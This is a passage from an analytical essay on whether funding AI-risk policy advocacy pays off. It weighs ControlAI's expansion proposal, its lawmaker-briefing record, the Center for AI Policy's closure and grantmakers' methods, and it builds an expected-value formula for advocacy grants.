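A smooth curve through the two estimates implies that doubling the budget raises the chance of success by about 39%. That is in line with the lobbying studies, where doubling raised the effect by 22% (Kang) or about 50% (Meng). But ControlAI's estimates are unusually large. Kang's formula implies that a lone supporter who spent $50 million on an energy provision would raise its chance of passing by about 0.1 percentage points, roughly a hundredth of what ControlAI expects for a much harder goal. Kang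 studied companies' lobbying on small budgets, so the formula may not apply to a public campaign of this size, but the difference is large enough to need an explanation.

The two estimates also don't show what the next $1 million would do. On the smooth curve, a group that spent $5 million a year would already have a 3% chance, and another percentage point would cost only about $3 million. But ControlAI says it would need roughly $50 million to have a real chance. If that is right, $1 million might achieve almost nothing unless other donors followed.

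ControlAI acknowledged that the probabilities were mostly gut feeling. Two of its staff guessed separately after considering six conditions, and both arrived at about 10% and 30%. The group must keep its culture while growing very fast, its advertising must reach as many people as it expects, and it must keep raising money. Superintelligence must become a top-ten issue in the United States and two or three other major countries. Governments must act on the right understanding of the danger. Finally, the United States and China must join the ban, or the countries that do join must be able to deter the rest.

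For all six conditions to have a 10% chance of holding together, each needs an average chance of 68%, given that the earlier ones have held. If each has a 50% chance, the chance that all six hold is 1.6%, and at 30% it is 0.07%. The last condition looks much harder to meet than the first. The fourth does too, since a poll in June ranked AI 29th of 39 issues.

Readers of the proposal asked why the larger budget would bring a 30% chance and not 3% or 0.3%. One wanted to see a record of accurate forecasts, such as past predictions of what a programme would cost and achieve. ControlAI took the probability out of the title. One of the two staff members replied that working through the conditions had lowered the original guess. He or she added that anyone can lower such an estimate by adding more conditions, and that every model of public opinion rests on gut guesses. Adding conditions can indeed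 lower an estimate, but that doesn't support 10% over 1%. A funder can learn more by checking the steps ControlAI has already attempted.

### What the new money would buy

| | Record in 2026 | Forecast at $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff briefing Congress | about 1 | about 18 |
| Members of Congress met in person | 18 | all 535 within 3 to 6 months |
| Advertising views in the United States | about 200 million | about 2 billion |
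| Supporters on the email list | 180,000 | 2 million |
| Share who act on an emailed request | about 2% | above 0.2% |

ControlAI's best evidence comes from briefing lawmakers, but most of the new money would go to other work. It would hire about 24 people to brief Congress and state legislators. Even at $350,000 each, they would cost $8.4 million, a sixth of the budget. At $500 million it would only double or triple its American policy staff, and much of the rest would pay for advertising. ControlAI expects that spending 30 times as much on advertising would bring 10 to 15 times as many views, so each view would cost two to three times as much. In the worst case, it expects only four times as many views, each costing 7.5 times as much.

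ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, which led to only about five to ten signatures on its campaign statement, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. In the United States, 2% of two million supporters would be 40,000 people, or about 92 in each House district, and 0.2% would be about nine per district. A congressional office could easily overlook either number, which may be why ControlAI plans to concentrate on a few states.

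### Later hires and later lawmakers

When a reader asked how well the third, fourth and fifth American hires would do, ControlAI said they should do at least as well as the first had at the same stage. It said that it relies on a repeatable method instead of personal connections, and that each new supporter makes the next one easier to win. Its best evidence is from Canada, where one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year and helped bring about several parliamentary hearings. But that success may be due to the particular employee rather than the method, as with the staffer whose briefings worked in the veterans experiments.

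The plan for Congress assumes much faster work than ControlAI has managed so far. To meet all 535 members in three to six months, each of 18 advocates would have to meet five to ten a month. ControlAI says that one person met 18 members in five months, or 3.6 a month. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, also gives a total of 18, but over about nine months with 1.2 staff, or 1.7 a month per person. At those rates, 18 advocates would need eight to 18 months. They could reach every office much sooner by meeting aides, which ControlAI acknowledges may be necessary.

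The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that closed in 2025, had about ten staff near the end and held 406 meetings with congressional aides in two years, or about 17 a month. ControlAI, with about one employee in Washington, reached between 10 and 18 offices a month. The Center's staff also wrote reports and drafted model laws, but the comparison suggests that meetings don't rise in proportion to headcount.

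Diminishing returns could also set in if a group reaches the most willing lawmakers first. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes starting ControlAI's British meetings in late 2024 with parliamentarians who were already interested in AI, then finding that cold approaches worked better than expected. About one in three of the lawmakers briefed gave their support. By May 2026, according to lgonza, the rate was 48.5% over more than 160 meetings. If both figures are right, about 60% of the later meetings won support. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that each new supporter took less effort after the first 40 to 50, because supporters introduced their colleagues.

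Growth in the total number of supporters, however, appears to have slowed. The total had passed 100 by December 2025, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a rate of at least eight a month over the first year. lgonza counts 125 on May 5, 2026, which is at most five a month since December. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 125", though it may have used an old figure. ControlAI had also begun asking lawmakers for more than signatures, which may have slowed growth, but it may also be running out of willing lawmakers. A rising success rate doesn't rule this out, because it excludes everyone who ignored the invitation.

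lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest, with only about three people briefing politicians. lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, and discloses this. The ranking depends on who counts as a lawmaker. Of the 125 supporters, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and about half of the rest in the House of Lords. That leaves about 46 members of the House of Commons (MPs), or 2.9 a month. Zero Hour, a climate campaign with one or two parliamentary staff, won over 192 MPs in five and a half years, also 2.9 a month. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 in a year. ControlAI did have a harder subject, since few politicians had heard of superintelligence when it started.

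### Does a signature predict a vote?

ControlAI deserves most of the credit for the signatures themselves. When it began, only one sitting legislator in the world, the American representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. But other groups were also at work. PauseAI UK (2026), which wants to pause development of the most advanced AI, told Parliament that it had organised a cross-party letter with over 60 signatures and helped arrange a debate in December 2025.

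Signatories to the statement agree that superintelligence would compromise national security and ask Britain to deliver on its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". For Labour MPs, this means asking a government of their own party to keep its promise. Signing doesn't commit anyone to a ban.

There is good evidence that ControlAI put the subject on Parliament's agenda. Lord Hunt opened a Lords debate on an international moratorium in January 2026 by thanking the group for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill, drafted with ControlAI's input. The amendment would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres in an AI emergency, and would have required a report every six months on the causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security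 and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Eleven MPs backed it, about a quarter of the number who had signed the statement.

The House of Commons debated the bill on June 16, 2026, and rejected all three amendments it voted on by between 84 and 178 votes, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs did not vote on Sobel's amendment, so none of the signatories had to choose between the statement and their party. In July, lawmakers were still complaining that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole", according to Howse's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (2026).

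In September, Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, that would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Campaigners often use them to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). A British government can usually win a Commons vote without the votes of its own dissenting MPs, so the next sign of progress would be a commitment from ministers. ControlAI has far less access to ministers than industry does. lgonza found 530 meetings on AI between ministers and industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI.

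When a reader asked how ControlAI avoids chasing signatures for their own sake, the group replied that it had changed its goals before and had already moved on to harder ones. It now also counts public statements by lawmakers it has briefed that mention extinction risk or preventing superintelligence, and it had counted 21 in Britain when it published the proposal. Speaking publicly takes more commitment than signing, but it is still several steps from voting against one's party. Camp and colleagues' null results for lobbyists' briefings are another reason for caution.

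### From Westminster to Washington

A ban without the United States would leave out most of the leading AI companies. One reader thought a British, Canadian or European lead would have little influence, because congressional staff mostly deride even the EU's AI Act. The reader urged ControlAI to put at least 90% of its growth in the United States. ControlAI replied that two or three motivated countries could start the process and build popular support, and that working in more countries would raise the odds of finding them. It plans to spend 60% of its advertising money in the United States.

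British results may not transfer to the United States. MPs have small staffs, often two to five people, and García Martínez found that many valued a 45-minute briefing because they had little other help on the subject. Members of Congress have more aides and hear from many more lobbyists, so their support could be harder to win. But it could also be more useful, because American party leaders have less control over votes and a committee chair can do more for a bill than a British backbencher can.

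A bill now in Congress could test this. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI, which wants stronger safeguards, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, is petitioning for the bill, so ControlAI could claim only part of the credit if the bill advanced. Pinsent Masons judged the bill's prospects poor because the Trump administration and Republicans in Congress opposed it. Democrats have since won both chambers, but President Trump can still veto a bill, and a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

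That week, Trump also told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". This supports a more basic objection to ControlAI's plan. One critic argued that warnings about powerful AI had helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that convincing governments of its power could start an arms race. ControlAI replied that those founders were acting as entrepreneurs and researchers usually do, while democratic governments tend to be more cautious because many people share in their decisions. If the critic is right, some briefings have a negative return, and more funding would make matters worse. ControlAI tries to reduce this risk by always stressing that nobody could control superintelligence, but it can't ensure that politicians remember this warning as well as the claim about AI's power.

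### Will opponents respond?

ControlAI expects little extra opposition if it grows. Its staff say that the industry already spends hundreds of millions of dollars on influence, and that almost nobody who understands the risk of extinction would accept it. They contrast their campaign with those over abortion or marijuana, in which each side must keep trying to outspend the other.

The industry may have ignored ControlAI so far because the statement costs companies nothing, whereas a ban would cost them a great deal. In the contest model, when opponents choose their best reply, supporters' chance of winning is the square root of the ratio of their spending to the opponents' stake. If the industry had $5 billion at stake, supporters would have a 10% chance with $50 million and a 32% chance with $500 million, almost exactly what ControlAI estimates. The industry's best reply to $50 million would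 be to spend $450 million. But OpenAI alone is worth many times $5 billion. With a stake of $500 billion, the chances would be 1% and 3%.

This model leaves out public opinion, which could help ControlAI a lot, and some companies might accept a ban that applied equally to their rivals. But opponents only have to argue that the risk is remote or that China would ignore a ban, and many experts would agree with them.

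### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to require licences for the most advanced AI systems, and closed because it ran out of money. Its former staff blame funders' preference for research. They counted 202.5 full-time researchers on American AI governance in 2025 and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. They argued that advocates should be the larger group, because research changes policy only when someone takes it to lawmakers, and one researcher's work can serve many advocates.

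In a simple formula that multiplies research by advocacy, the next advocate adds 3.6 times as much as the next researcher if the two have equal weight, and the same amount if research has 3.6 times the weight. Nobody knows the true weights. The staff classified people by job title and did not publish the list. They also left out unions, child-safety groups and others who lobby for some of the same laws and can use the same research. California's SB 53 followed an expert report closely, so research sometimes reaches the law without a large team of advocates.

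The other explanation is that the Center did not perform well enough. A former employee acknowledged that it had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. Two founding members left early because of disagreements over direction. People familiar with the funders said that these problems mattered more than any dislike of advocacy, and the employee came to give the problems more weight. The employee also said that nobody really knows whether the work made a difference. The Center's clearest achievements were edits to three draft bills, which the sponsors' offices accepted.

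Both explanations are probably partly right. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker concerned with extinction risks, supported the Center several times, so not every funder avoided it. Others worried that a clumsy group could make AI a partisan issue or use up lawmakers' patience, which is a reason to set a higher bar for advocacy than for research. Either way, the Center's experience is a warning for ControlAI. The Center got into trouble by hiring quickly when it had around ten people, and ControlAI's proposal to replicate its British operation across the G7 countries would take it from fewer than 15 people to well over 100.

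### Are 501(c)(4) groups short of money?

Some advisers tell donors that a gift to a 501(c)(4) does more than a gift to a charity, because large funders avoid 501(c)(4)s. One adviser searched for the word "policy" in the grants that Coefficient Giving lists from its fund for AI risks, and found that only three of 158 in 2025 were for policy. A reader named five more of over $1 million each, including grants to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The adviser conceded that the word search was not a robust method. Those five grants raise the share from 2% to at least 5%, and the list may be incomplete.

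The corrected count still supports the narrower claim about legal form, since all five extra grants went to charities. The only grant to a 501(c)(4) that the adviser found was the $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024. The Long-Term Future Fund and Founders Pledge, which also support work on AI risks, seem to have avoided 501(c)(4)s too. But private foundations can give to these groups if they do the extra paperwork, so the claim that rules bar them from doing so is too strong.

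Some AI advocacy has also become less neglected. The Center's former employee guessed that donors gave a total of about $20 million a year to direct advocacy on AI risks. Anthropic has since given Public First Action a first gift of $20 million and, according to Gage, $40 million in total. Groups that work on elections are therefore no longer short of money, though small lobbying groups may be.

Another reader pointed out that charities campaigning on extreme AI risks, such as PauseAI US, are also short of money. If the shortage comes from the type of work and not the legal form, a donor who pays tax could fund public campaigning through a charity and keep the deduction. The 501(c)(4) is the better choice mainly when the work is lobbying beyond a charity's legal limit. For either type of group, scarce funding raises the marginal return only if the group has good uses for the money, and the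 Center's critics doubted that the Center did.

### What to ask for before multiplying a budget

A funder who is considering a grant several times the size of a group's present budget should ask for the following.

- **Every approach, including failures.** The group should list, by month and by employee, how many lawmakers it contacted, met and won over. This would show whether later hires and later lawmakers do worse.
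- **Spending by activity.** The funder needs to know what the last increase in the budget paid for and what changed afterwards.
- **Votes, not only signatures.** The group should compare supporters' votes and sponsorships with those of similar lawmakers it has not met.
- **A random order of meetings.** New staff can't meet everyone at once. If they draw the order by lot, they can compare lawmakers they have met with those still waiting, at almost no cost.
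- **Dated forecasts.** ControlAI could predict how many members of Congress it will meet and win over in six months with five more staff, and the funder could check before paying for 18.
- **Other donors' plans.** The group should say what it will cut without the grant, and who else might pay.

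## Turning the evidence into an estimate

Foundations have funded policy campaigns for decades, but they disagree about whether anyone can quantify what a grant achieved. Some judge the people they fund without calculating a grant's effect. Others assign probabilities, and at least one ranks applicants by the expected effect of the next thousand dollars.

### Judging groups or judging campaigns

In 2011 the political scientist Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation official, argued in Stanford Social Innovation Review that evaluating a single advocacy project is almost impossible. Supporters of health reform and of the climate bill had campaigned for years with similar methods, but Congress passed only health reform, and Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might be mainly luck. Funders also can't just copy what worked last time, because opponents adapt. Mass phone calls to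 Congress lost most of their effect once every cause was organising them.

"The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy" (Teles and Schmitt, 2011) advises funders to judge organisations over many years. A good group notices political shifts early, changes tactics when old ones stop working and has the trust of others in its field. A funder should spread its money widely, expect most efforts to fail and judge the whole portfolio over the longest period it can.

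The results of a portfolio of grants can be as hard to interpret as those of a single campaign. If a foundation makes 30 grants of $5 million, and each raises a different bill's chance of passing by one percentage point, there is a 74% chance that the $150 million changes no outcome. If each grant added 10 points, that chance would be only 4%. Boards may also lose patience before making that many grants. In NCRP's *Philanthropy and Organizing*, a funder of Health Care for America Now, the campaign for the 2010 health law, doubts that the board would have paid for more organising if the campaign had failed.

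Ivan Barkhorn, Nathan Huttner and Jason Blau replied to Teles and Schmitt in *Assessing Advocacy*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review. They cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that experts develop reliable intuition only in fairly regular environments and after long practice, as chess players do. Politics is much less regular, so they proposed a scoring method. The funder rates nine conditions from 1 to 5, including the political timing, the campaign's leadership and its champions inside government. Averages of these scores give the probabilities of getting onto the agenda, of adoption and of implementation, and the funder multiplies the probabilities for the stages still ahead to get the overall chance of success. The funder does this twice, with and without the campaign, and the difference is the campaign's contribution.

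The contributions they report are very large. The chance of success for a campaign to limit oil shale leasing in the western United States rose from about one in five to about one in two. They credit advocacy groups with adding around 60 percentage points to the chance of passing a 2009 law that protected land in Wyoming from drilling.

Part of the gap between these figures and those in the lobbying studies may be real, since these were small fights that funders had chosen carefully. But the method also makes small effects hard to record. If a score of 1 means 0% and a score of 5 means 100%, raising one of the five adoption conditions by one step adds 5 percentage points to the chance of adoption. That is nearly 100 times the average effect Kang found for energy lobbying. The scores are more useful for identifying what a campaign lacks than for estimating its chance of success.

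### Case histories and rare successes

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, found few histories of philanthropic successes, so it commissioned its own. *History of Philanthropy Case Study* (Griffes 2015) summarises one by Benjamin Soskis on the health law. Soskis concluded that philanthropic money as a whole was critical to the law's passage, but he could not separate one funder's contribution from another's, partly because the funders had coordinated. One funder's role was clearer in the passage of a narrower law. According to Coefficient Giving, Tamara Mann Tweel found that the Pew Charitable Trusts played a central role in a 2012 law on the safety of drug supplies.

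Histories of laws that passed can't show how often similar efforts fail. *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* describes how Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, asked Baumgartner, Teles and Schmitt whether anyone had added up the results of many philanthropic campaigns. Apparently nobody had. The essay also roughly estimates the cost of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's tobacco work. If $700 million produced 10 million fewer smokers, the foundation spent $70 for each person who quit or never started. That gives the foundation all the credit. If it deserved a tenth, the cost would be $700 per person.

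Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* describes how the organisation now chooses grants. The organisation would value a grant certain to prevent 500 deaths the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, and it expects a few successful grants to do a disproportionate share of the good. It was the first major funder of the movement to relax American housing rules, and that movement has since won a major California law. It also funded advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, but most of the public money that advocates sought never came.

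A method that allows for many failures is hard to prove wrong, because poor judgement would also produce a run of failures. Coefficient Giving's staff therefore forecast the odds of success and later check those forecasts against the results. Coefficient Giving suspects its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic.

### Marginal value curves

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, comes closest to measuring marginal returns directly. Its evaluators, called recommenders, draw a curve for each applicant that shows how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). In an earlier round, software gave out the budget $1,000 at a time, with each recommender in turn choosing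 the applicant whose next $1,000 seemed most valuable.

Suppose the first dollar to group A does 10 units of good, and the value of each additional dollar falls steadily to zero at $1 million. For group B, the value starts at 6 units and falls steadily to zero at $3 million. A recommender with $1.5 million would give A about $583,000 and B about $917,000, at which point another dollar to either group would do about 4.2 units of good. If another $500,000 arrives, B should get about $417,000 of it and A about $83,000, even though A has the better average return. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross Cause Fund* makes the same point about whole causes, where splits based on past averages can become outdated.

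The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025, then simulated larger budgets in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). It recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In the simulations, the Action Fund received another $90,000 when the budget was $5 million larger, and another $840,000 when it was $15 million larger. Recommenders apparently saw more urgent needs elsewhere but thought the Action Fund could use much more money. The simulation also divided the last $10 million among recommenders by a different rule, which may explain part of the jump.

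The curves are still opinions. In 2025 the fund's main panel recommended $12,000 for Encode, a co-sponsor of California's SB 53, while a panel concerned with freedom recommended $504,000 and one concerned with fairness recommended nothing. The panels had different goals, but a 42-fold gap suggests that a single evaluator's number is weak evidence. Applicants can also influence the curves by asking for more. If the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at the amount requested, a group that asks for $400,000 reaches half its starting value at $200,000, while a group that asks for $200,000 reaches half at $100,000.

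### The formula

The curves rank applicants, but they don't show whether the best applicant is worth funding. For that, a funder needs an estimate in units that also apply outside advocacy:

expected net benefit = Δp × s × V − H

Here Δp is the change in the law's chance of passing, s is the chance that the law lasts, V is its value if it lasts, and H is the expected harm from backlash or a badly designed law. Dividing the grant by Δp × s gives the cost per lasting law. Before counting H, the grant is worth making if the funder values a lasting law at more than this cost.

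The table applies this to a hypothetical $5 million grant.

| Added chance of passage | Law has a 25% chance of lasting | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | $40 billion | $20 billion | $11 billion |
| 1 point | $2 billion | $1 billion | $560 million |
| 5 points | $400 million | $200 million | $110 million |

The cost changes 100-fold from the top row to the bottom but less than fourfold across the columns. Refining the estimate of s therefore addresses a smaller source of uncertainty than refining the estimate of the variable that changes between rows.

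The 0.05-point row comes from lobbying records. Under Kang's formula, a lone supporter who spends $5 million on an energy provision raises its chance of passing by about 0.06 points. If supporters had already spent $10 million, the next $5 million would add only about 0.009 points, and at that rate a lasting law would cost more than $100 billion.

The middle row comes from the contest model. If supporters have spent $10 million, opponents have spent $50 million and other forces carry a weight F of $110 million on each side, another $5 million in support raises the chance of success by one percentage point. The bottom row applies the model to an obscure state bill. With $1 million spent for the bill, $3 million against it and F at $20 million, the same $5 million adds about 5 points. Experiments on low-profile state bills make an effect that large plausible, but they measured votes and cosponsorships,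 not whether bills became law.

A funder who can't tell which row applies should average the gains in probability. Suppose the odds are 60% for the first row, 35% for the second and 5% for the third. The average gain is 0.63 percentage points, which gives a cost of $1.6 billion per lasting law. Averaging the three costs instead would give a misleading $12 billion. The best case accounts for 40% of the expected gain despite its 5% odds, while the most likely case accounts for only 5% of the gain. Even a sound estimate therefore depends heavily on a scenario that probably isn't true, so a funder should ask for the best evidence on that scenario in particular.

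### Will the law last?

The 50% figure has better support than the figures for passage. Among very close American state ballot measures since 1900, just under 80% of those that passed were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that failed, many of which passed on a later attempt. Passing raised the chance of having the policy a century later by about 40 percentage points. The estimated gain is about 60 points for a campaign that no one would have repeated. A value of 50% lies between the two and allows for repeal and for the chance that a defeated bill comes back.

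AI laws could be less durable than past policies, because policies that attracted more interest after the vote were less durable, and interest in AI is growing. Congress weakened the 2022 climate law within three years. The draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have suspended many state AI laws at once, so a funder with grants in ten states can't treat the resulting laws' chances of survival as independent. A law can also remain in force after the technology it covers has changed, for instance if its computing-power threshold no longer identifies the most capable models.

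Protecting a law after it passes also costs money. The Center for Evaluation Innovation's *Could Foundations Have Mounted A Better Defense of the Affordable Care Act?* examines what funders did to protect that law. Teles and Schmitt would ask any group seeking a law how it plans to protect it.

Political science helps least with estimating V. If a law lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, it is worth $1 billion. If the reduction is a tenth of that, the law is worth $100 million. The grant in the middle row would roughly break even in the first case and lose most of its money in the second, so people who agree about how well lobbying works can still disagree about the grant.

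### Adjusting the estimate

The middle estimate of $1 billion per lasting law still assumes that other donors would not have given any of the $5 million. Other funders are growing quickly. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026, and that Longview Philanthropy will go from $60 million to $350 million. These rough figures cover technical research as well as policy. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) says that Watney is hiring grantmakers for American AI policy. A policy research charity probably has a better chance of finding another donor than it did a year ago, but a 501(c)(4) that mainly lobbies has fewer alternatives.

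If another funder would have made the grant, the donation frees that funder's money for something else. Suppose there is a 50% chance of that, and the funder's next best grant is half as good. The donor's expected effect then falls by a quarter, and the cost per lasting law rises from $1 billion to $1.3 billion. Matching offers raise a similar issue. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, made $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations conditional on outside donations. A donor who unlocks a match brings the group more money, but the match adds to the donor's effect only if the fund would otherwise have spent that money on something less useful.

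Some grants speed up a law that would have passed anyway. California got a narrower AI law a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. If a bill's benefits arrive evenly over ten years and a failed bill would certainly return and pass two years later, passing it now adds two years of benefits, or 20% of the value. The funder should then replace the 50% with 20%, and the cost becomes $2.5 billion. Applying both figures would count the later attempt twice. The discount should be smaller if the first two years matter most, as they would if dangerous systems arrived soon.

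Opponents also respond. In the earlier contest example, an industry that chose its best reply cut the supporters' gain from 1.4 points to 0.8, which would raise the $1 billion figure to about $1.8 billion. Spending that only offsets an opponent's still has value. If industry adds $5 million against a bill and a donor's $5 million restores its chances, the donor has prevented a fall, even though the bill's odds look unchanged. Karnofsky, in *Exploring Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, calls this kind of giving "inherently adversarial" and doubts that it will yield proven, repeatable methods. Funders on opposite sides who expect to cancel each other out could both do better by agreeing to spend less, though neither could easily check that the other had complied.

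Together, these three adjustments raise the cost from $1 billion to about $5.8 billion. This nearly sixfold increase is large, but much smaller than the 100-fold range from the first term.

Work on a bill's text can lower the cost of a given expected gain. Suppose a bill has a 75% chance of passing, keeping an audit requirement would make it 10% more valuable, and an experienced negotiator who costs $300,000 has a 5% chance of saving that requirement. The expected gain is 0.375% of the law's value, the same as adding 0.375 percentage points to its chance of passing. Per dollar, that is about six times as good as the middle row. If the negotiator's chance is only 0.5%, it is worse than the middle row. The late removal of audits from SB 53 makes the 5% figure plausible, but nobody knows how close that decision was.

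### When a grant does harm

Advocacy can make the outcome it seeks less likely. Coefficient Giving warns that a badly run campaign can set back a policy goal, and it weighs the worst plausible case for each grant as well as the best. Teles and Schmitt write that a small early win can alert opponents, use up supporters' energy and let politicians feel they have dealt with the problem. State AI laws may already have had such an effect, since companies cite the differences between them as a reason for federal preemption.

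These harms need not shrink when the benefits do. Suppose a law would be worth $3 billion if it lasted, and has a 50% chance of lasting if it passes. A $5 million grant that raises its chance of passing by one percentage point has an expected benefit of $15 million. Suppose the campaign also has a 2% chance of making AI safety a partisan issue, which would cut the chance of a later $10 billion law by 5 points. That expected loss of $10 million leaves $5 million, just enough to cover the grant. If the campaign adds only 0.05 points, its expected benefit falls to $750,000, but the expected loss may still be $10 million. A loud campaign is therefore more likely to have a negative return when the bill has almost no chance of passing than when it is closely contested.

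The law might also turn out badly, for example by burdening small developers without reducing risk or by locking in tests that soon become useless. The ballot measures suggest that bad policies last as long as good ones. If a law has an 80% chance of being worth $3 billion and a 20% chance of doing $2 billion of damage, its expected value is $2 billion, and the funder should use that figure for V.

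### Learning while giving

A funder can reduce some of this uncertainty by giving in stages. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a group would add 5 points with $5 million and an 80% chance that it would add only 0.05, with the effect spread evenly over the money. Giving the full $5 million at once adds an average of 0.21 points per $1 million. Suppose instead that the funder gives $1 million first, and the other $4 million only if a review is favourable. If the review is right 80% of the time, the funder spends $2.28 million on average and gets 0.37 points per $1 million, nearly twice as much. If the review is no better than a coin toss, the figure falls to 0.21. Staging raises the return only if early results are informative, and in advocacy they often aren't.

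The Survival and Flourishing Fund already works this way to some extent. The fund says most applicants that get a quick "speculation grant" receive the money within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months. In 2025 the early grants came to $590,000 more than the full review later recommended for the same groups, or about 9% of the early money. That is a modest cost for faster funding, but the 9% would be a poor estimate of the error rate, because the reviewers had little more evidence of actual results than the people who made the early grants.

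Staging has a drawback, because a group that might lose its funding every spring will struggle to keep the lobbyist whom offices have come to trust. European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* reports that many of its grantees' victories in 2025 took years of continuous work, and argues for flexible, lasting support. The funder could guarantee core salaries for three years and make only the expansion conditional.

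Before making a grant, a funder should write down the bill's chance of passing with the grant and its chance without it. The difference is the funder's Δp, and recording it in advance keeps the funder from deciding after a victory that the grant was decisive. Nobody can check this difference directly against results, because telling a 5% passage rate from a 6% rate would take about 8,000 bills with grants and 8,000 without. Researchers can, however, check intermediate forecasts, such as how many committee members will sponsor the bill by March. Barkhorn and colleagues suggest rescoring a campaign after each major event, which is how their oil shale campaign discovered that its allies in government lacked the authority to make the change it wanted.

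Randomly choosing which legislators to brief on each bill can let researchers measure one step between funding and regulation, the effect of briefings on cosponsorship, instead of guessing at it. If 10% of legislators would normally cosponsor a bill and a briefing raises that share by 4 percentage points, researchers need about 1,000 legislator-bill pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A coalition that followed 14 bills in a 150-member legislature could reach that number in one session.

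### Spending early or holding a reserve

Some money may do more if held until an accident or scandal puts AI at the top of the agenda. Suppose $5 million adds 1 point in an ordinary year and 3 points in a crisis, and a crisis comes one year in five. The chance of at least one crisis in three years is 49%, so money held that long would add an average of 1.5 points, even if it had no effect when no crisis came. If a crisis only doubled the effect, waiting would gain nothing. Waiting also helps only if the funder can pay quickly when a crisis comes. A six-month grant round would have been too slow for the last days of the talks over SB 53. Coefficient Giving says it once took a grant from proposal to approval in three days.

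The case for spending early is strong, however. A reserve can pay for advertising in a crisis, but not for relationships that take years to build. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation began its tobacco work in 1991 and was spending about $20 million a year by 1993, but it made little progress toward its goals until after 1996. Early advocates also face fewer opponents and can shape the legislative text that other states copy.

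Funding for AI safety is also growing. The totals in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* more than triple from 2025 to 2026, with some double counting. If advocacy budgets also tripled, and doubling them raised their total effect by 22% to 50%, as the lobbying studies suggest, an extra dollar would achieve only about 46% to 63% as much as before. Money held in reserve would have to make up for that decline as well as for the delay. A reserve makes most sense when grantees can't yet use more staff well, as happened when the Center for AI Policy hired too quickly. A funder with $5 million might commit $3 million to core staff now, make $1 million conditional on results and hold $1 million for a crisis. Holding money back is harder to justify when a group is ready to grow and a bill is already moving.

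### If the regulation is harmful

Someone who thinks an AI law would do more harm than good can use the same formula with a negative V. The supporters' grant then has a negative return, its backlash counts as a benefit, and money spent against the law has a positive return. If the law would do $10 billion of damage and would have a 50% chance of lasting once passed, spending $5 million to lower its chance of passing by 2 points saves an expected $100 million. Using two points instead of one is reasonable here, given Kang's two-to-one advantage for lone opponents.

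Opponents have to apply the same adjustments. Other companies might have paid for the campaign anyway, and supporters will respond to it. A defeated bill often comes back, so blocking it may only delay it. Preemption would last longer, but it requires passing a law, which is harder than blocking one. When a bill is likely to pass, opponents may gain more by narrowing it, as they did with SB 53.

Many funders will be unsure whether a law is good or bad. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of being worth $10 billion and a 40% chance of doing $10 billion of damage. Its expected value is $2 billion, so if it has a 50% chance of lasting, a grant that raises its chance of passing by one percentage point is worth $10 million. If research settled the question first, the funder would support the law only in the favourable case, and the grant's expected value would rise to $30 million.
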